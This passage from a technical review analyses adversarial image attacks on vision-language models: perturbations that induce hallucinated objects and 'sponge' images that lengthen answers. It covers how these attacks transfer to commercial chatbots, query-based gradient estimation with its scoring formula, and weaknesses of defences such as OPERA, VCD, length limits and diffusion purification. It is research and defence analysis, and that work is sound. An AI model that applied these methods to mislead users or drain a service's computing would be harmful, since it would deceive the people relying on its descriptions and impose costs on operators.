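Less accurate later text can probably explain only part of the increase in hallucination from verbose images. Suppose the first 64 tokens of InstructBLIP's attacked answers were as accurate as its ordinary answers, with 23.7% of objects false. If object mentions were spread evenly, about 82% of the objects in the remaining text would have to be false for the average to reach 55.6% over 140 tokens. That is far above the 28% estimated for LLaVA-1.5's later text. The models differ, but the gap suggests that the attack also makes the beginning of the answer less accurate.

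### Damage to what the model sees

The perturbation could cause hallucination directly by changing the visual information that reaches the language model. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, MiniGPT-4 describes the original image as a motorcycle parked beside a forest road. Given the verbose image, it mentions a man in its first sentence and says in the second that he is sitting on the motorcycle. The length of the answer can't explain an error in its first sentence.

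Another example fits the explanation based on later text. BLIP-2's answer begins with a boy and a large bird, which also appear in its answer for the original image, and only later adds a crocodile, the boy's father and a dog. The examples show that both kinds of error occur but not how common each is.

Gao and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to map the parts of an image that most influence the output. The maps centred on an object mentioned in the caption for original images, but spread across the whole picture for verbose images. The wider spread might mean the perturbation disrupted the model's vision, but an answer that mentions many objects should also produce a wider map. Zheng and colleagues found dispersed attention for hallucinated objects in unattacked answers too, so the maps don't show the cause.

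Comparing image vectors is similarly inconclusive. CLIP's vectors for the original and verbose images had a cosine similarity of about 0.97, which suggests that the perturbations had little effect on CLIP's encoding. However, the attack optimised each perturbation against the target model, whose encoder may respond to it more strongly.

### Random text

The uncertainty and diversity losses could also produce false objects by making the words more random, since random text would mention many objects unrelated to the image.

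This explanation fits BLIP's incoherent answers best, but about half of the objects in the mostly fluent answers from InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 were also absent from the images. Random wording therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the losses could still make a fluent model mention less likely objects.

How well an answer matches the image can depend more on the attack's losses than on the answer's length. On BLIP-2, answers under NICGSlowDown were less than half as long as those for verbose images, but they scored even lower on CIDEr, which measures overlap in wording with human captions (0.027 compared with 0.099). This is probably because NICGSlowDown uses a loss that penalizes the words of the current caption. CIDEr doesn't measure hallucination, though, and Gao and colleagues give CHAIR scores only for original images and the full verbose-image attack.

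A more direct test would be to calculate CHAIRᵢ for answers lengthened with the stopping loss alone. If those answers were just as long but much more accurate, the other two losses would be causing much of the hallucination.

### Hallucination without longer answers

The attention-sink attack increases hallucination while keeping answers at roughly normal length. Wang and colleagues contrast it with verbose images, which make answers about eight times longer and therefore easy to notice. An attacker who wants a reader to believe a false description has good reason to keep it at a normal length.

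Their results for unaltered images also show that a longer answer can be more accurate. Under beam search, Shikra wrote 46 words per image, and GPT-4 judged 53.2% of them to be part of a hallucination. Under greedy decoding, it wrote 91 words per image, and GPT-4 judged 48.6% of them to be hallucinated. This shows that length alone doesn't determine the share of hallucinated words, but not that extra words improve accuracy, because the decoding method changed too.

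A sponge example can produce a very long answer with little hallucination. If a model repeats the word "dog" two thousand times for a photograph of a dog, it wastes a lot of computation but names no false object. Attacks that use repetition may therefore cause much less hallucination than verbose images, even when they produce longer answers.

### Cutting attacked answers short

Researchers could measure how much of the hallucination comes from later text by cutting each attacked answer to the length of the model's answer for the original image and scoring it again. If the share of false content fell to the level in the original image's answer, the extra hallucination would be in the added text. If it stayed high, the attack would have affected the answer from the start, through damaged visual information or the losses that encourage varied text.

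Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their own attack. They tested a defence that stops an answer just before the first attention sink and measured the share of hallucinated words in what remained. The ranges cover three perturbation budgets.

| Answers | InstructBLIP, words | InstructBLIP, hallucinated | MiniGPT-4, words | MiniGPT-4, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image, full | 103 | 77.3% | 80 | 56.0% |
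| Attacked image, full | 99–104 | 78.1–78.4% | 78–83 | 59.4–61.1% |
| Unaltered image, cut | 47 | 52.6% | 51 | 53.7% |
| Attacked image, cut | 45–49 | 63.1–70.0% | 51–52 | 56.6–59.9% |

On InstructBLIP, both the later text in an answer and the perturbation increase hallucination. Truncating the answers for unaltered images lowered the hallucinated share by 25 percentage points. Among the truncated answers, which were all about the same length, the attack raised the share by 10 to 17 points, so it must have made the opening less accurate.

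The attack raised the hallucination score of InstructBLIP's full answers by only about one point. Roughly 95% of the words in the later text were already hallucinated for unaltered images, so the attack could add few errors there. A score for the whole answer can therefore hide most of an attack's effect on the opening. On MiniGPT-4, the attack added 3 to 6 points whether or not the answers were cut.

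This experiment can't settle the question for verbose images, which use different losses and produce much longer answers. Wang and colleagues also cut each answer at a sink instead of at a fixed length, so the stopping point depended on the model's attention. The cut answers were often incomplete, and their quality scores fell from about 9 to between 5 and 6.5, which may have affected GPT-4's judgement of individual words.

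Researchers could also lengthen answers without altering the image, by blocking the end-of-sequence token until the answer is as long as the one for the verbose image. Any extra hallucination would then come from the forced continuation, not from a perturbation. Zheng and colleagues induce hallucinations in a related way, replacing the end-of-sequence token of a finished answer so that the model has to name more objects, which are more likely to be false. Comparing CHAIRᵢ for the length-matched answers with CHAIRᵢ for answers to verbose images of the same scenes would show how much hallucination the perturbation adds at equal length.

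## Do the attacks work on models the attacker cannot inspect?

Both attacks can affect models that the attacker can't inspect, but it is hard to predict how well they will work on a particular model. The attacker can build an image using a surrogate model that they can inspect and hope the image also affects the target. They can also send the target many altered images and keep the changes that help.

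### What the attacker needs

In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises an image on a surrogate model, without using the target, and then uploads it to the target once. VMA, which optimises an image to produce an exact output, transfers poorly between models. Transfer should be easier for hallucination attacks and sponge examples, because a much wider range of outputs counts as success.

A query attack needs feedback from the target model but no surrogate. *VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lengthens the target's answers using their text and token probabilities. ChronoPatch, the attack by Xing and colleagues, uses only the length of the finished answer.

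| Attack | Feedback from the target | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a surrogate | None | None |
| VLMInferSlow | Text and the 100 highest token probabilities at each position | About 5,000 |
| ChronoPatch | Length of the finished answer | Hundreds to tens of thousands |

### Hallucination by transfer

In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang and colleagues built images on each of four open models and tested them on the other three. The table shows the change in the share of hallucinated sentences, in percentage points. Where the surrogate and the target are the same model, the result is white-box.

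| Surrogate | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | +5.50 | −0.20 | +3.68 | +3.19 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | +2.46 | +2.74 | +2.66 | +10.90 |
| MiniGPT-4 | +6.05 | +1.22 | +6.46 | +5.91 |
| Shikra | +4.57 | +5.15 | +2.73 | +3.36 |

The twelve transfers added 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.5 for the white-box attacks in the same table. Eleven of the transfers also beat random noise of the same size, if the budgets were those that the white-box figures imply. The attack's effect is small in both settings, and transfer reduces it only slightly.

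The image encoder seems to matter most. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 share one type of encoder, and LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra share another. Transfers between models with the same type of encoder added 6.4 points on average, and transfers between models with different types added 2.8. Sharing a language model didn't help as much. InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 all use versions of Vicuna, but transfers between LLaVA-1.5 and the other two added only 1.5 points on average. Attention sinks in the answer form in the language model, so this is further evidence that the perturbation works largely by disturbing the encoder.

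The largest result, 10.90 points on Shikra, is more than twice what the attack achieved in the same test when Wang and colleagues built the images on Shikra itself. An attack with access to the target should normally do at least as well as one without it. The result may be partly chance, or the attention losses may track hallucination so loosely that optimising them on the target helps little.

Transfer was weaker on the short questions of OK-VQA. At a budget of 8/255, transferred images lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on average, compared with 5.8 for white-box images. Images crafted against MiniGPT-4 lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy by 9 points, but images crafted against LLaVA-1.5 made MiniGPT-4 more accurate at two of the three budgets. Wang and colleagues suggest that the occasional gains come from limitations in the human answers. The gains could also be due to chance, since the test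 seems to have used only 100 questions.

### Hallucination in commercial models

Wang and colleagues also tried their images on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both now superseded. They report rises of 3.40% and 5.32% in hallucinated words, without saying in the text which figure belongs to which model. If these are percentage points, like the paper's other results, they are weak evidence, because random noise at 5/255 raised the same score by 5.29 points on InstructBLIP.

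Newer tests show that altered images still affect commercial models, although the tests measure different things. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tries to disrupt the parts of an image that support the words of its description. It reports that direct transfer works less well on commercial models because they differ more from the available surrogates. For these models, it therefore optimised each image against several surrogates at once and varied the input during the search. With these additions, the attack outperformed earlier ones on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4.

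One of its measures is the CLIP similarity between the image and the model's answer. Like CLIPScore, this similarity is an unreliable sign of hallucination because a vague or incomplete answer also lowers it.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives clearer examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described an altered picture of a panda as a dog and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural environment. These attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker chose the dog and the elephants in advance. The examples show that such images can still work after current products process them. Because the examples were selected, they don't show how often this happens or whether an untargeted attack would work as well.

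### Longer answers by transfer

Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of test with verbose images. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens on MS-COCO.

| Images made on | BLIP | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered) | 10 | 9 | 64 | 45 |
| BLIP | 319 | 36 | 92 | 229 |
| BLIP-2 | 14.5 | 227 | 109 | 297 |
| InstructBLIP | 63 (doubtful) | 140 | 140 | 271 |
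| MiniGPT-4 | 49 (doubtful) | 141 | 100 | 321 |

Images made using BLIP-2 raised MiniGPT-4's output to 297 tokens. This increase was 91% as large as the one from images made using MiniGPT-4 itself. The BLIP-2 images had almost no effect on BLIP.

Two of the BLIP results are probably wrong, because they show more energy per token than the 0.84 to 1.29 joules BLIP used in the main tests. The images from InstructBLIP supposedly made it use 142 joules for 63 tokens, or 2.2 joules per token, and those from MiniGPT-4 made it use 316 joules for 49 tokens, or 6.5 per token. Both results closely resemble the figures for InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 on unaltered photographs, so they may have ended up in the wrong rows. In that case, the attack failed in the only credible test of transfer to BLIP.

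The encoder may explain part of this pattern too. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use the same type of encoder and take images of 224 by 224 pixels, while BLIP has a different encoder and takes images of 384 by 384. But these differences don't always prevent transfer, since images made on BLIP lengthened MiniGPT-4's answers from 45 to 229 tokens.

Wang, Yao and colleagues found much weaker transfer. Verbose images they built on other models changed the average answer length of seven open targets by −7% to +18%. However, they report using only 50 optimisation steps for their white-box tests, compared with 1,000 in the original work. Even with full access to BLIP, their verbose images made its answers only 125% longer on MS-COCO, whereas Gao and colleagues reported a 31.8-fold increase. If the transferred images were also optimised for only 50 steps, the test is weak evidence of how well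 a fully optimised verbose image transfers.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

VLMInferSlow replaces the gradient with an estimate. The attacker adds a small random pattern to the current perturbation, then subtracts the same pattern, and compares the target's scores for the two images. If adding the pattern gives the higher score, the attacker moves the perturbation in that direction. With q random patterns μᵢ, the estimated gradient is

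ĝ = (1/q) · Σ [ S(δ + ημᵢ) − S(δ − ημᵢ) ] / (2η) · μᵢ

Here δ is the current perturbation, η sets the size of the random patterns, and S is the score the attacker wants to raise. Wang, Yao and colleagues used five patterns, so each step takes ten queries and 500 steps take 5,000. Each estimate is rough because five random patterns cover only a tiny part of the possible changes to about 150,000 pixel values.

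The score combines three parts:

S = length + 0.5 · S_stop + 0.1 · S_var

The attack can use answer length directly because it does not differentiate the score. The other two parts change more smoothly than length. S_stop is higher when the end-of-sequence token is less likely, with full weight on the last position, a tenth of that weight on the one before, and so on. S_var works like the uncertainty loss for verbose images but covers only the 100 most likely tokens at each position.

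On MS-COCO, the attack lengthened answers by 128% on a small version of Flamingo, 79% on LLaVA-1.5, 61% on Qwen2.5-VL and 47% on MiniGPT-4. Flamingo's percentage is large partly because its captions are normally very short. One grew from 6 to 39 tokens. These increases are far below the best white-box results, but the attack didn't need access to the models' weights. The average perturbation on Flamingo was equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 7 on the 0 to 255 scale, although the attack limits the total change to the image, not the change to each pixel.

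The full VLMInferSlow attack needs token probabilities, which is a serious restriction because a service may return only text. Wang, Yao and colleagues assume that most major commercial services also return these probabilities, but they tested only open models. Their ablation suggests that the attack could still work without them. A version that used only length made Flamingo's answers 64% longer, half the increase from the full score. Xing and colleagues say that VLMInferSlow relies on token-level probabilities, which is true of the full method but not of this version.

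### Using only the finished answer

ChronoPatch searches for small coloured patches that make the answer longer. It begins with 100 candidates, each with random patches placed mostly near the centre of the image. After each round, it keeps the 32 candidates that produced the longest answers, then combines and mutates them to make new ones. It also saves successful textures and sometimes inserts them into later candidates.

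Once the search finds a patch that works, a second phase makes it less visible. For each image, ChronoPatch checks only whether the answer is still longer than a threshold, set at 1.3 or 2 times the ordinary length depending on the model. It moves the patch's pixel values back towards the original until the answer is only just long enough. It then tests random changes around that point to find a direction that makes the patch fainter while keeping the answer above the threshold.

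The patches cover up to 5% of the image, and the pixels inside them may change by any amount, so the attack has no perturbation budget ε. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that a viewer may still notice the patches after the second phase.

On MS-COCO, Qwen3-VL-8B's average answer grew from about 403 to 938 tokens, close to the limit of 1,024. The effect on BLIP was small. The paper reports a 48% increase, but its average lengths imply about 32%.

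Some models produced very long answers under much simpler searches. On Qwen3-VL, trying random patches produced an answer that reached the length limit for 63% of images, compared with 96% for the full search. Xing and colleagues used greedy decoding with no control on repetition, which makes loops more likely, so much of the result may reflect how easily Qwen3-VL loops under those settings.

How many queries the attack needs is unclear. Xing and colleagues report an average of 961 for the search on Qwen3-VL and 794 in another test of the same model. They also say that stopping the search at 30,000 queries would keep only about 93% of the increase in length, which is hard to reconcile with an average below 1,000. Making the patch less visible takes thousands more queries. Larger models also need more. Within 500 queries, the attack reached the length limit on 92% of images for the 2-billion-parameter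 Qwen3-VL but 36% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

### ChronoPatch on commercial services

Xing and colleagues also ran ChronoPatch through three commercial interfaces, with at most 500 queries for each.

| Model | Increase in answer length | Response time compared with the original image |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 81.5% | 2.25× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.4% | 1.82× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.6% | 2.29× |

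These tests are the most direct evidence that a sponge example can work on a recent commercial model without access to its internals. The effects are modest, and the average answer never doubled in length. The table of results doesn't give the number of images or a comparison with random patches, so it is unclear how much the optimisation contributed.

The response times are less reliable than the answer lengths. On the open models, both rose by similar proportions, but Claude's response time more than doubled while its answers grew by only 38%. The researchers measured time from the customer's side, so the results include delays caused by the network and by load on the service. They sent requests for original and altered images in random order, which should reduce this problem but can't remove it, especially in a small test.

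The search also takes a lot of computing compared with the gain. If each of the 500 queries takes about as much computing as an ordinary answer, it would take about 610 uses of the finished image on ChatGPT-5, or 1,330 on Claude, for the extra text to consume as much computing as the search did. An attacker who only wants to consume computing time could send more requests instead.

### Resizing, compression and model updates

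A service may resize or compress an image before the model receives it, and both can weaken a perturbation. A query attacker has an advantage because every test image passes through the same processing as the final one, so the search selects for patterns that survive it. A transfer attacker has to guess what the service does, but can vary the image during optimisation to help the perturbation survive several kinds of processing.

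The attacks still partly work after image processing that the attacker didn't plan for. Xing and colleagues applied four common changes to their images for Qwen3-VL and measured how much longer the answers were than for unaltered images.

| Processing | Increase in answer length |
|---|---|
| None | 111% |
| Random resizing and padding | 68% |
| JPEG compression | 59% |
| Blurring | 56% |
| Fewer colour levels | 45% |

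Each change removed about two-fifths to three-fifths of the increase. By contrast, using fewer colour levels only lowered VLMInferSlow's increase on Flamingo from 128% to 124%. ChronoPatch may be more sensitive because its second phase makes the patch as faint as it can while keeping the answer long, which leaves little margin for further changes. Differences in the models and the strength of the processing could also explain the gap.

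Compression can also change answer length without an attack. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that heavy JPEG compression of ordinary photographs made BLIP's answers 29% longer on MS-COCO and 36% longer on ImageNet. A fair test should therefore compare the processed attack image with an original image processed the same way.

A model update could weaken an attack much more, because an image optimised for the old version must transfer to the new one. If the provider keeps the same encoder and retrains only the language model, the transfer results suggest that much of the effect may survive. A new encoder or a different input resolution could remove nearly all of it, as happened when verbose images optimised for BLIP-2 were used on BLIP. Neither Xing and colleagues nor Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the same image before and after an update, so these predictions are inferred from transfer between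 separate models.

### Laboratory tests and real incidents

The tests on commercial models show that altered images can affect live products, but they weren't real-world attacks. The researchers sent the images and received the answers themselves, then compared those answers with the ones for the original images. None of these papers describes an outside attacker using a hallucination attack or a sponge image against a service's customers. Shumailov and colleagues' earlier test on Microsoft's translation service, which used text, was also an experiment run by researchers.

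Such attacks may still have happened unnoticed. A user who receives a false description would probably take it for an ordinary mistake, since models make many. An answer that is 40% or 80% longer than usual would also look normal in an operator's records. A query attack should be easier to recognise while under way, because the service receives hundreds or thousands of versions of the same picture, but a transferred image may arrive only once.

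## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

Length limits and quotas are the most dependable defences against sponge examples, because they cap the computation no matter how the attacker made the answer longer. Defences against hallucination attacks are weaker. Several methods reduce ordinary hallucination, but some of them lose most of that benefit when the image is perturbed.

### Limits on the length of an answer

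A length limit caps the computation used for one answer, but that computation can still be many times higher than normal. If a task normally takes 10 tokens, an answer can grow to about 51 times its normal length under a limit of 512 tokens, and to five times under a limit of 50.

Based on measurements by Gao and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 uses an estimated 37 joules per request plus 6.5 per token. Limiting answers to 512 tokens therefore caps the energy per request at about 3,400 joules, ten times the ordinary amount, and a limit of 100 tokens caps it at about 690, twice the ordinary amount. Lower limits also reduce the average damage. BLIP-2's answers to verbose images averaged a little under half of every limit tested, so halving the limit roughly halved the extra text.

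An attacker could reply that operators can't set the limit very low, because it must suit the longest honest request. A service that transcribes documents may need 2,000 tokens for a dense page, and the same limit gives a short caption enormous room to grow. But an operator can set a different limit for each task. The lengths in this example are only illustrative:

| Task | Ordinary length | Largest increase with one limit of 2,000 | Separate limit | Largest increase with separate limit |
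|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short caption | 10 | 200× | 50 | 5× |
| Detailed description | 100 | 20× | 250 | 2.5× |
| Transcription of a page | 1,500 | 1.3× | 2,000 | 1.3× |

Separate token limits for different tasks work best when the operator writes the prompt. If a website only captions uploaded photographs, its operator knows that 50 tokens are enough. In an open chat service, an attacker can ask for a transcription and get the highest limit, so the operator also needs to limit each user's total usage.

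Limits on output length can also harm honest users. In the ChronoPatch tests, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote about 403 tokens on average for unaltered MS-COCO images, so a limit of 250 tokens would cut off many ordinary answers. The operator would have to ask the model for shorter descriptions as well.

### Quotas and scheduling

A quota limits the tokens, processor time or money that one user can consume in a given period, so an attacker who uploads verbose images uses up their own allowance. Quotas also slow attacks that search for a perturbation by querying the target. VLMInferSlow needs about 5,000 queries per image, which would take 50 days with a quota of 100 images a day.

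Attackers can get around a quota by opening many accounts. A quota can also hurt the victim when the attacker's images reach the model through the victim's account. If an attacker uploads verbose images to a website that pays for captions, those images use up the website's quota, and its other visitors get no captions. The quota still prevents a large bill, but the website would need separate limits for its own visitors to keep the service running.

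OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. Its recommendations include rate limits, user quotas, timeouts and monitoring of resource use. OWASP also advises services to reveal token probabilities only when necessary. Hiding them would block the full version of VLMInferSlow but not attacks such as ChronoPatch that use only the length of the answer.

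Scheduling determines how much one user's long answer delays everyone else. With continuous batching, the main danger is an attack that fills the server's cache memory, such as Fill and Squeeze. Limiting each customer's cache memory would address this directly, but might leave memory unused at quiet times.

### Detecting loops and encouraging the model to stop

A repetition detector stops an answer once the model starts to loop. The simplest kind looks for repeated word sequences. RecurrentDetector, a method covered in Zhang and colleagues' survey of resource-consumption threats, instead looks for repeated activation patterns inside the model. This might catch some of the loops that a text filter misses. The text filter tested against ChronoPatch often missed loops.

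Neither kind of detector is likely to stop verbose images, because the losses used to make them encourage varied text. A detector can also stop legitimate answers, since tables, lists and computer code often contain repetition. Operators can reduce this risk by checking for repetition only after an answer has passed its expected length.

Another approach makes the model more likely to stop. PD³F, also in the survey, combines request scheduling with a boost to the end-of-sequence token. Adding a constant b to the token's raw score multiplies its odds by eᵇ. If an attack has lowered the chance of stopping to 0.2% at every step, the average answer is 500 tokens long. Setting b to 3 raises the chance to about 3.9% and shortens the average to about 26 tokens. The boost may also end answers to ordinary requests too early, and an attacker who knows about it can try to lower the chance of stopping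 further.

Other methods give each request a reasoning budget that depends on its difficulty, or let the model reason step by step only when it is uncertain. Both save computation on ordinary requests, but an attacker may be able to exploit them. A sign with a demanding task written on it could make a simple road scene look difficult, and verbose images, which are optimised with a loss that raises the model's uncertainty, could trigger extra reasoning.

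Zhang and colleagues point out that most of these methods aim to make ordinary use more efficient, not to withstand an attacker. They consider system-level defences effective against severe overload in text-only models, but found few comparable defences for models that accept images. There is therefore little evidence that repetition detection and boosted stopping work on vision-language models, whereas a length limit works the same way for any model.

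### Methods that reduce ordinary hallucination

Wang and colleagues tested the attention-sink attack against five published methods for reducing hallucination. Two of them change how the model chooses its words:

- OPERA watches for attention sinks during beam search and lowers the scores of candidate answers that depend on them.
- VCD (visual contrastive decoding) compares the model's predictions for the image with its predictions for a distorted copy. It favours words that the clear image supports more strongly.

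Two more defences retrain the model. "Less is more" teaches the model to end its answer before it runs out of visible things to describe. LRV-Instruction adds training examples with false premises so that the model learns to reject such premises. The fifth defence, LURE, leaves the model unchanged and trains a second one to find and rewrite mentions of doubtful objects in the finished answer.

VCD's rule shows why a method that reduces ordinary hallucination may not stop an attack. For each candidate token k, it calculates

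new score(k) = (1 + α) · l(k | image) − α · l(k | distorted copy)

where l is the model's raw score and α sets the strength of the correction. If the model would mention a car in any park scene, the car scores about as highly with the distorted copy as with the original, and VCD gives it no advantage over words that depend on the image. But a false object that comes from a perturbation does depend on the image. Suppose the car scores 2 with the altered image and 1 with the distorted copy, because the distortion has destroyed part of the perturbation. With α = 1, its new score is 2 · 2 − 1 = 3, so VCD has made the false object more likely. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

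The table gives the share of hallucinated sentences with each method. The ranges cover perturbation budgets of 2/255, 5/255 and 8/255.

| Model and defence | Unaltered images | Attacked images | Largest rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, OPERA | 50.3% | 52.3–55.9% | 5.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VCD | 51.4% | 54.5–62.4% | 11.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, "Less is more" | 43.7% | 46.2–52.8% | 9.0 |
| MiniGPT-4, OPERA | 43.7% | 57.1–60.8% | 17.1 |
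| MiniGPT-4, LRV-Instruction | 67.2% | 69.7–71.4% | 4.2 |
| MiniGPT-4, LURE | 48.6% | 58.2–60.0% | 11.4 |

### Did the attack break every defence?

Wang and colleagues conclude that their attack broke every defence and returned hallucination to its undefended level. Hallucination rose in all 18 tests, which is unlikely to be chance. But seven of the rises were below four points, and random noise alone moved the score by up to five points without defences. The team did not test random noise with the defences on.

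The claim about the undefended level is only partly true. OPERA offers the clearest comparison because it uses beam search, and Wang and colleagues also tested the undefended models that way. For images with the same budget, the table shows how many points lower the share of hallucinated sentences was with OPERA than without it.

| Model | Unaltered | ε = 2/255 | ε = 5/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
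| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.4 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 14.4 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 5.6 |

On LLaVA-1.5, OPERA helped about as much under attack as on unaltered images, though the highest score under attack, 55.9%, was still below the 59.6% that the undefended model reached on unaltered images. On MiniGPT-4, most of the benefit disappeared under attack, and nearly all of it did at a perturbation limit of 5/255. This is surprising for a defence designed to counter attention sinks. Wang and colleagues suggest that OPERA handles only the sinks that arise naturally, but that doesn't explain why it held up on LLaVA-1.5.

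It is unclear from the published figures whether "Less is more" is a strong defence or almost useless. Its highest score under attack on LLaVA-1.5 was 52.8%, well below the undefended model's 59.6%, but the two scores may come from different decoding rules. The undefended score comes from beam search, and Wang and colleagues don't name the rule they used with "Less is more". If it was greedy decoding, the undefended model scored 45.2% on unaltered images and 53.0% under the strongest attack. The defence would then have lowered hallucination by only 1.4 points before the attack and 0.3 points during it.

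LURE lost more clearly. Its attacked scores were above the undefended score for unaltered images under all three decoding rules.

LRV-Instruction gave little protection even without an attack. On unaltered images, MiniGPT-4 hallucinated in 67.2% of sentences with this method, compared with 54% to 58% without it. Wang and colleagues cite the method as an example of a broken defence, noting that 75.5% of words were hallucinated under attack, more than in the undefended model. But with LRV-Instruction the figure was already 70.8% on unaltered images, so the attack did not cause most of the hallucination.

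Wang and colleagues don't describe optimising the images again with each defence switched on. An attacker who did so might be more effective, particularly against OPERA, because its penalty depends on the attention weights that the attack manipulates.

### Stopping before an attention sink

The defence that cuts an answer off just before the first attention sink needs the model's attention weights, which anyone running the model can access.

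Wang and colleagues report that this defence reduced the length of answers by 45.36% and their quality by 63.67%, but these figures appear to be the shares that remained. On InstructBLIP, the full answer to an unaltered image averaged 102.89 words, and GPT-4 rated its fluency at 8.58 out of 10. With the defence, the mean of the four averages for unaltered and attacked images was 46.68 words for length and 5.46 for fluency. Dividing these by the original values gives the reported percentages, so the true losses are about 55% of the length and 36% of the quality. On MiniGPT-4, the same calculation gives losses of 35% and 29%.

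These are still serious drawbacks, and the protection varies by model. The shortened answers to attacked images were more accurate than full answers to unaltered images on InstructBLIP, but not on MiniGPT-4. Ending the answer at the last complete sentence before the sink would avoid incomplete text and might raise the quality rating.

### Checking each sentence against parts of the image

In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Robust Local Perception Search*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025; not the team behind verbose images) tested their proposed defence on attacked images from the start. They noticed that a model that failed to name the objects in a perturbed image could still recognise a dog when asked only about the left side of the image.

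Local Perception Search (LPS) first asks the model to list the objects in the top, bottom, left and right of the image. The model then writes its answer one sentence at a time. For each sentence it produces several candidates, and LPS keeps the one with the highest score:

R = α · cos(list, candidate) + β · CLIP(image, candidate)

The first term measures how closely the candidate matches the model's own list of objects, and the second uses CLIP to measure how well the candidate matches the image. The weights α and β set how much each term counts.

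The test used 1,000 images with perturbations crafted on several surrogate encoders, without access to the target. The baseline also chose between candidate sentences, but used only the CLIP score. The table gives benchmark scores (higher is better) for perturbations optimised over 100 or 500 steps.

| Model | CLIP only, 100 steps | LPS, 100 steps | CLIP only, 500 steps | LPS, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
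| Qwen2.5-VL | 47.7 | 49.5 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 78.0 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 61.4 | 65.4 | 61.5 | 64.2 |

The gains range from 0.1 to 4 points, and the comparison at 100 steps may be unfair. Gao and colleagues state that they used four candidates per sentence, but their LPS scores at 100 steps match the six-candidate results in a separate test of different numbers of candidates. With four candidates, LPS scored 47.7 on Qwen2.5-VL and 78.0 on Llama 3.2 Vision, the same as the baseline on both. If the baseline used four, the extra candidates could explain the whole gain on these two models. On Phi-3.5 Vision, a gain of 1.5 points would remain.

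LPS adds an extra pass to list the objects and makes the model write every sentence several times, so it multiplies the computation the operator has to run. This could make sponge examples more damaging, because if a perturbed image leads to long sentences, the model may have to write four or six of them at each step. The search stops after ten sentences, but only a token limit would end a sentence that never reaches a full stop.

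### More robust image encoders

The defences above act on the model's text, so the perturbation still reaches the language model. A robust encoder is designed to give an altered image nearly the same vectors as the original. In principle, this would help against hallucination attacks, sponge examples and targeted steering, since all three depend on small pixel changes altering the encoder's output.

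The usual method is adversarial training, in which the encoder learns from perturbed images. One way to express the goal is

minimise over θ: average of max ‖f_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖², with no value of δ larger than ε

Here f₀ is the original encoder, f_θ is the new one with weights θ, and δ is the perturbation. For each training image, an inner search finds the perturbation that moves the vectors furthest, and the training step then adjusts the weights to undo that movement. Because f₀ supplies the target vectors, the language model may be able to use the new encoder without retraining.

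The inner search makes training take several times more computation, and the encoder may lose accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues measured this loss on a classifier that sorts small pictures into ten classes. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under attack at ε = 8 from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. A vision-language model also has to read small text and recognise fine details, and these abilities could suffer more than sorting pictures into ten classes. An operator who adopts a robust encoder to prevent hallucination should check that it doesn't increase hallucination on unaltered images.

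There is some evidence that adversarial training can limit the extra computation an attack causes. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a version that restored the speed and stability of perception systems under attack on small devices. Those systems don't generate long answers, so the result may not apply to verbose images. Wang and colleagues didn't test the attention-sink attack on a robust encoder, although their transfer results suggest that the encoder matters a great deal.

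Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of change the encoder saw in training. The coloured patches of ChronoPatch and VidDoS change a few pixels by any amount, and a printed sign doesn't depend on a perturbation. An encoder that resists faint noise may still pass the content of a patch or sign on to the language model.

### Purifying the image

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the model. Compression and resizing are simple forms of purification, but they only partly weakened ChronoPatch.

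A diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, can remove adversarial perturbations more thoroughly. The operator adds enough random noise to drown out the perturbation, and the diffusion model then reconstructs a clean picture. More noise removes stronger perturbations but also destroys more of the original. The reconstruction may blur a number or add a plausible object, and the vision-language model would then describe something that wasn't in the user's image. Running a diffusion model on every upload also takes extra time and energy, which an attacker could exploit by sending many ordinary images.

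Wang and colleagues suggest diffusion-based purification as a future defence but don't test it. *DiffAttack*, one of the two papers they cite for it, is about attacks that evade such purification. An attacker who knows the purifier can include it in the optimisation and search for a perturbation that survives. The random noise the purifier adds makes this harder, but the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. A convincing test of purification therefore has to include this kind of attacker as well as images crafted for the undefended model.

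### Detecting uncertain answers

A detector doesn't repair the image or the answer. It flags suspicious answers so that a person can check them or the system can refuse to act on them. Huang and colleagues proposed a detector that measures uncertainty inside the model. They treat each feature in the last layer as evidence for or against each possible next token, and combine the evidence into two scores:

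conflict = Σⱼ ηⱼ⁺ · ηⱼ⁻

ignorance = Σⱼ exp(−eⱼ⁻)

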